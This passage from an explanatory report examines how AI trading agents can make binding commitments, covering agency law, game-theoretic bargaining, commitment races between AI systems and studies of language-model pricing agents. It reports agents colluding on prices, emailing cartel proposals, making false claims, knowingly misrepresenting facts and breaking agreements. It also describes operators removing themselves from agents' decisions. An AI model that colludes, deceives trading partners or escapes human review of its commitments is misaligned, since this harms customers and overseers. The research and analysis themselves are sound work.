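They preferred a certificate that an intermediary issues to each person only once per market. The intermediary checks who is applying but signs the new name without seeing it, much as someone could sign a letter inside a sealed envelope through carbon paper. Traders can then keep their real names private but cannot escape a bad record.

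### Who answers in law for an agent's promise

Knowing who runs an agent also gives the pump maker somebody to sue. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains that an agent's promise can bind the principal if the principal gave the agent authority, or if the principal's words or conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent had it. A principal that wants to avoid being bound usually argues that the person was never its agent or went beyond the agreed limits.

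Software does not fit this definition well. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a legal agent agrees to act under the principal's control, and software can't agree to anything. But the company may still be liable, because a court can treat the software as the company's tool.

PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) discusses a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal took a similar view. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The tribunal held the airline responsible and rejected its argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity.

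In August 2026, a US appeals court called a Perplexity AI assistant that shops on Amazon for its users "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes", according to Mondaq's *Who’s Really At The Keyboard?* (2026). National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that, on the evidence before it, the court found that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The decision concerns computer-access laws and leaves contract claims open, so it has little direct bearing on promises.

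A company may also become bound by approving a deal after its agent has made it, which lawyers call ratification. Consumer Finance Monitor's *Agentic Commerce Is Coming* presents ratification as one way existing law could hold companies to contracts their AI agents negotiate. It also warns that proving what an agent agreed to may be difficult, which is another reason to get signatures. If the tractor maker has publicly limited its agent to sales of 5,000 bearings, a buyer could hardly claim to have reasonably relied on a promise of 50,000.

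In promise theory, unlike agency law, no agent can promise anything on behalf of another. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies that rule to legal responsibility in order to trace who caused a failure. But the pump maker needs the tractor maker's agent to be able to bind the company, because the company owns the bearings and can pay damages.

### What an enforcer must be able to see

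A court, an escrow service and a future customer all need to know what the companies agreed to do and whether they did it. How much they need to find out depends on the arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who enforces it | What they must observe | What they must be able to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | The other company | Whether it got what it was promised | Stop cooperating |
| Reputation | Future partners | What happened in other people's deals, and why | Recognise the cheat and treat it differently |
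| Deposit, escrow or contract | A third party | Whether each side met the terms | Hold and transfer money |
| Mediator | The mediator | Who has delegated | Act for both companies |

Repetition needs the least evidence, because the pump maker knows whether the bearings arrived. Reputation needs the most, because many strangers have to judge a dispute they did not witness. A mediator makes both moves itself, so it does not need to detect a breach. To do this for physical goods, it would need control of the warehouse.

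The evidence must also match the terms. A haulier's scan of a crate does not confirm its contents, so the companies could pay an inspector to count the bearings, or agree that the pump maker has two days to object. The second option is cheaper, but a dishonest buyer could object to good bearings.

### What the language still does

If the deposit is large enough, the tractor maker's agent no longer needs to persuade anyone that it is sincere. But its promise must still specify what counts as keeping it, so that the enforcer can judge. Wyse and colleagues make this point about written contracts, which let an outside enforcer see what the agents agreed before it intervenes. If the contract is ambiguous, the enforcer may give the deposit to the wrong company.

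The ratings in ERC-8004 show how enforcement can fail without shared meanings. Xiong and colleagues found that reviewers used the label "review" for both scores out of 5 and scores out of 100. On Base, 730 of the 764 ratings above 100 were revenue figures. Averaging these ratings would be meaningless even if every reviewer were honest. A common language could standardize the scales, but it would not stop anybody from buying fake ratings for a fraction of a cent.

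Under repetition, language has a different use, because the companies still have to settle on cooperation. Cheap talk could not solve the one-off prisoner's dilemma, but repetition changes the game. Suppose the chance of another sale is 80%, and each company chooses between grim trigger and always defecting. Their average total payoffs are:

| | Tractor maker uses grim trigger | Tractor maker always defects |
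|---|---|---|
| Pump maker uses grim trigger | 10, 10 | 4, 7 |
| Pump maker always defects | 7, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. If the pump maker believes "I will cooperate as long as you do", it will cooperate too, and the tractor maker then does best by keeping its word. Aumann's objection still applies, because a tractor maker that plans to defect gets 7 instead of 5 if the pump maker believes the message. But trusting the message is much less risky than in the earlier stag hunt. The pump maker does better by cooperating if it is more than 25% sure that its partner will cooperate, whereas joining the other manufacturer's order required more than 87.5%.

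## Threats, races to commit first, and collusion

An agent that can bind itself to cooperate can usually also bind itself to do harm. The promise "I will ship if you pay" and the threat "I will wreck this deal for both of us unless you give way" are both conditional, and a deposit or an attested program can back either one. Assurances can also serve extortion, because a threat works only if the victim expects to be spared for complying. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* gives the example of ransomware, which becomes more effective if the attacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment.

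Singh's scheme suggests a partial safeguard against threats, because the creditor of a commitment can release the debtor from it. A company facing a threat would release the threatener at once, though it would not release a supplier whose shipment it was waiting for. If every commitment in a language were owed to the listener, AI systems could therefore use it to make binding promises but not binding threats. A threatener could still bind itself by making a commitment to a third party, as Schelling's house buyer did with the bet.

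### The game of chicken

Suppose the two manufacturers save 10 by ordering jointly from the better supplier and have to divide the savings. Each can insist on 6 or give way. If both give way, they split the savings evenly. If both insist, the order falls through. The pump maker's payoff is listed first.

| | Tractor maker gives way | Tractor maker insists |
|---|---|---|
| Pump maker gives way | 5, 5 | 4, 6 |
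| Pump maker insists | 6, 4 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve. If the tractor maker insists with probability *q*, the pump maker averages 6(1 − *q*) by insisting and 5(1 − *q*) + 4*q* = 5 − *q* by giving way. Insisting is better only if *q* is below 1/5. In one equilibrium, each company insists one time in five. Each then averages 4.8, and the order falls through 4% of the time.

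Suppose the tractor maker's agent hands the negotiation to a program that accepts nothing less than 6, and proves this to the pump maker. The pump maker can get 4 by giving way or 0 by insisting, so it gives way. The tractor maker has gained by removing its own option to accept less. In the sale of the bearings, a binding promise made both companies better off, but here the commitment leaves the tractor maker with 1 more than an even split would, and the pump maker with 1 less.

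The pump maker would like to do the same. If both lock in a demand for 6 before either sees the other's commitment, both get 0 and neither can back down. Suppose they split evenly if neither commits. The choice between committing now and waiting is then a game of chicken with the same payoffs, so the power to commit only moves the contest earlier. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems, describes such a collision in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026). Two AIs each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, and because checking takes time, each learns too late that the other has done the same.

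### Kokotajlo's argument

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, argues in six steps that advanced AI systems could fall into this trap with disastrous results.

1. Some agents choose entirely by expected consequences. They do not care how a situation arose, for instance whether somebody created it by bullying them.
2. Such an agent will threaten others if it expects them to give in and not retaliate.
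3. It will also give in to credible threats, unless its reputation matters enough to it.
4. The agent that commits first can therefore largely control the other. "First" refers to what the agents know, not to clock time: the other has to learn of the commitment before making its own.
5. Each agent therefore wants to commit early, before it has thought much about the consequences, although all would do better if everyone learned more first.
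6. Agents that commit in ignorance of each other can make incompatible commitments and be unable to withdraw them.

In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up in all-out war.

These are two standard definitions of a reasonable split, and they can give quite different results. Suppose the savings of 10 come as credit with the supplier, and the pump maker can use at most 5. The Nash solution is the split with the largest product of the two gains, which is 5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could get, which is 10 for the tractor maker and 5 for the pump maker, so the tractor maker gets 6.67 and the pump maker 3.33. If each company commits to the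 definition that favours it, they demand a total of 11.67 from savings of 10. A shared language could fix one meaning of "fair", but the companies would have to accept that meaning before either knew which definition it would prefer.

The third step is the weakest for ordinary trade. Kokotajlo grants that reputation usually matters more when the stakes are low, and two manufacturers that expect to trade for years have good reason not to reward threats. People also seldom fight costly battles over threats. But Kokotajlo replies that an AI could make a drastic commitment just by altering its code, and that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people. He is still not certain that the problem is a big one.

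An operator who can overrule an agent can prevent a collision, but this power also weakens the agent's threats. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* warns that operators may therefore remove themselves from the decision. The Soviet Union did something similar with its Perimeter system, often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Keeping a person nominally in charge may not be enough. In 2003, an automated US missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but trusted the system.

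### Three replies

Companies can avoid a collision by committing conditionally. The tractor maker could bind itself to accept an even split if the pump maker has bound itself to the same rule, much as programs that read each other can cooperate. Both companies need a common format for conditions that refer to other commitments, and each must be able to check the other's commitment before its own takes effect. They also need to define a fair split the same way. If one rule requires a split of 5 and 5 and the other requires 6.67 and 3.33, neither condition is met.

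Another reply is to refuse to reward threats. If the tractor maker knows that the pump maker will never accept less than 5, it gains nothing by demanding 6. But refusing every time destroys the whole deal whenever somebody makes such a demand anyway. Refusing only some of the time can be enough to deter it. Suppose the pump maker accepts a demand for 6 with 80% probability. The tractor maker then averages 4.8 by making the demand, less than the 5 it would get from an even split, and the deal still usually goes through.

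A commenter on the Center's agenda expects smart agents to solve the problem with a policy like this. The agenda's author objects that such a policy deters only threateners that know about it before they commit. An agent that expected a victim more likely to give in may already have committed to its demand. The policy therefore works only if both sides know about it early and agree on which demands count as threats.

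Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed a third approach in 2022, called a safe Pareto improvement. It changes how agents bargain so that all of them are better off, whatever strategies they would otherwise have used. The agents keep making their usual demands but arrange for conflicts between those demands to do less damage, so they don't have to agree on a fair split.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes programs that do this by renegotiating. When their demands clash, each program proposes a better outcome, and they adopt it if the proposals match. According to the Center's agenda, this can leave each side at least as well off as if it had fully conceded. In the joint order, a clash would then give each company 4 instead of 0. If each company still insisted one time in five, the average payoff for each would rise from 4.8 to 4.96.

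But the companies may not keep their old demands. Once each gets 4 from a clash, insisting is never worse than giving way. It earns 6 instead of 5 if the other company gives way, and either choice earns 4 if the other insists. Both companies may then insist every time and get only 4. The agenda recognises this danger and expects agents to take part only if doing so does not encourage the other side to demand more. How to define or check this condition is still an open question.

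A "surrogate goal" is another safe Pareto improvement, intended for threats of destruction. Suppose the tractor maker's agent starts to care about a worthless file, and gives in to threats against it as readily as to threats against the bearings. A threatener that finds it easier to delete a file than to destroy bearings will threaten the file instead. If it carries out the threat, it destroys nothing of value. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements* traces the idea to unpublished work by Oesterheld in 2016 and a blog post by Tobias Baumann in 2017.

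The threatener has to believe that the agent will give in to protect the file. According to the agenda, the agent arguably also has to adopt the surrogate goal before anyone makes other bargaining commitments. Agents that rush to commit may therefore lose the chance to use this remedy.

### Promises between sellers

A commitment can also work as both parties intend and harm someone else. Suppose the pump maker can buy from two bearing manufacturers. The sellers are in a prisoner's dilemma of their own, because they both earn more if they both charge high prices, but each gains by undercutting the other. The pump maker benefits when they fail to cooperate.

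Language models can set high prices without communicating with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit. The agents were instructed to pursue long-run profit, with no mention of collusion. The researchers ran the experiment 21 times with each of two sets of instructions, and both led to prices above the competitive level. Instructions that stressed profit led to higher prices than instructions that mentioned selling more by undercutting, and the firms' total profit came close to a monopolist's.

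Fish and colleagues then reset the runs to earlier points and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent charged substantially more afterward. The general result also held for GPT-5.2.

But high prices do not prove that anyone is enforcing them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, copied a running market, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price, and compared the other seller's next move with its move in the original. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only GPT-5.2 punished the cut, lowering its own price by about the same amount. A firm that cared only about its current profit would have lowered its price by 29% to 44% of the cut. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars did not start one.

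Such silent collusion is also fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested pricing agents based on the model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to value future profits.

| Sellers | Prices above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
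| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Credible commitments could remove some of these obstacles. A short-sighted seller that left a large enough deposit would be as reliable as a patient one, and sellers could give each other signed records of their prices.

### Cartels by email

When agents can write to each other, some openly propose cartels. In *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026) studied 2,583 emails from Vending-Bench Arena, an Andon Labs simulation in which agents run competing vending machines for a year. The agents' instructions neither encouraged nor prohibited collusion. The researchers classified 12.6% of the emails as misaligned, mostly for containing false claims. About a fifth of those, nearly 70 emails, involved collusion. In one, Claude Opus 4.6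 proposed that competitors charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water.

Agents kept 57% of the promises to transfer money or goods that they made in misaligned emails, compared with 32% of those they made in neutral emails. An agent may therefore be reliable towards its partner and still harm its customers.

Price agreements were less reliable in a July 2026 round. The agents were all buying drinks for $1.50. GPT-5.6 Sol persuaded its two competitors to charge at least $2.15, then cut its own price to $2.14, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Reece (2026). Vending Times reports that Claude Opus 5 broke 11 agreements in the test, Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one.

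The gain from undercutting can be large. Suppose 90 customers a day all choose the cheapest machine. If three sellers charge $2.15, each sells 30 drinks and earns $19.50. A seller that charges $2.14 sells all 90 and earns $57.60. But if each seller had to forfeit a $40 deposit for every day it went below $2.15, undercutting would leave it with only $17.60, less than it earns by keeping to the shared price. The same kind of deposit that could let the pump maker and the tractor maker trade bearings safely could also help their suppliers overcharge them.

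### What competition law looks for

Li and colleagues explain that Section 1 of the US Sherman Act and Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibit agreements between competitors to coordinate, even if the competitors never carry them out. Classic examples are agreements to fix retail prices or divide up customers. If real companies had agreed to the $2.15 minimum, Sol's immediate cheating would probably not have been a defence.

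A collusion case is harder to bring when the parties have not communicated. The World Economic Forum's *Artificial intelligence, algorithmic pricing, and collusion* (2019) noted that most countries did not treat collusion as illegal if it involved no communication or explicit intent. Two agents that keep their prices high without communicating may therefore be breaking no law. If they write "I will stay at $2.15 if you do", they have created evidence of an agreement.

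Publishing a pricing program may also be risky. Fish and colleagues quote a law firm's advice to keep pricing algorithms secret, because regulators could construe disclosure as communication with competitors. A seller that shows its code to a rival to earn its trust would seem to take this risk. Sharing data can attract regulators' attention too. Keppo and colleagues say that the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, which sells software for setting rents, targeted information-sharing that allowed coordination. Daniel Glad, an official at the department, said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so a company can't easily blame its software.

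The same wording can express a harmful promise or a harmless one. "I will if you will" could refer to a price floor or to the two manufacturers' joint order. Li and colleagues classified pooling purchases to meet a supplier's minimum as neutral. With a shared language, agents could label each promise by subject, such as a retail price or a purchase, so that software could flag suspicious ones, but a dishonest agent could choose the wrong label.

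### Who should be able to read the promises

If agents recorded their commitments in language that people can read, an investigator could find the $2.15 price floor with a simple search. An operator could notice that its agent had locked in a demand for 6, and cancel the commitment if there was still time. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends deciding which kinds of commitments AI agents may make and keeping people involved when the stakes are high. People can hardly do this without understanding what an agent has promised.

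Readable promises would not expose all collusion or deception. The agents that Fish and colleagues tested raised prices without sending any messages. Li and colleagues found 69 emails that looked harmless, even though the sender's reasoning showed that it was knowingly misrepresenting something.

Making every commitment public would also weaken a company's bargaining position. Suppose the pump maker has authorised its agent to spend up to $10,000 on bearings. A tractor maker that can read that limit has little reason to offer the bearings for $9,000. Competitors could also work out the pump maker's production plans from its orders.

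Publicity can help a cartel because its members need to see who is cheating. In Keppo and colleagues' experiment, two sellers raised prices much less when one of them had less data. A public register would have mixed effects on commitment races. It would let a company check for an existing commitment before making its own, which would prevent some conflicting commitments. But a threat works only if the victim knows about it, so the register would also reward whoever committed first.

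Most of these harms arise because rivals and trading partners can read the commitments, which regulation does not require. Companies could keep a plain-language copy of each commitment, publish only its cryptographic fingerprint and the time, and show the text to a court or regulator when required. Nobody could then change the text unnoticed, and competitors would not see the prices in it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* calls for research on this kind of privacy-preserving monitoring. But later inspection cannot stop a threat that executes automatically, so a person should read any commitment containing one before it takes effect.
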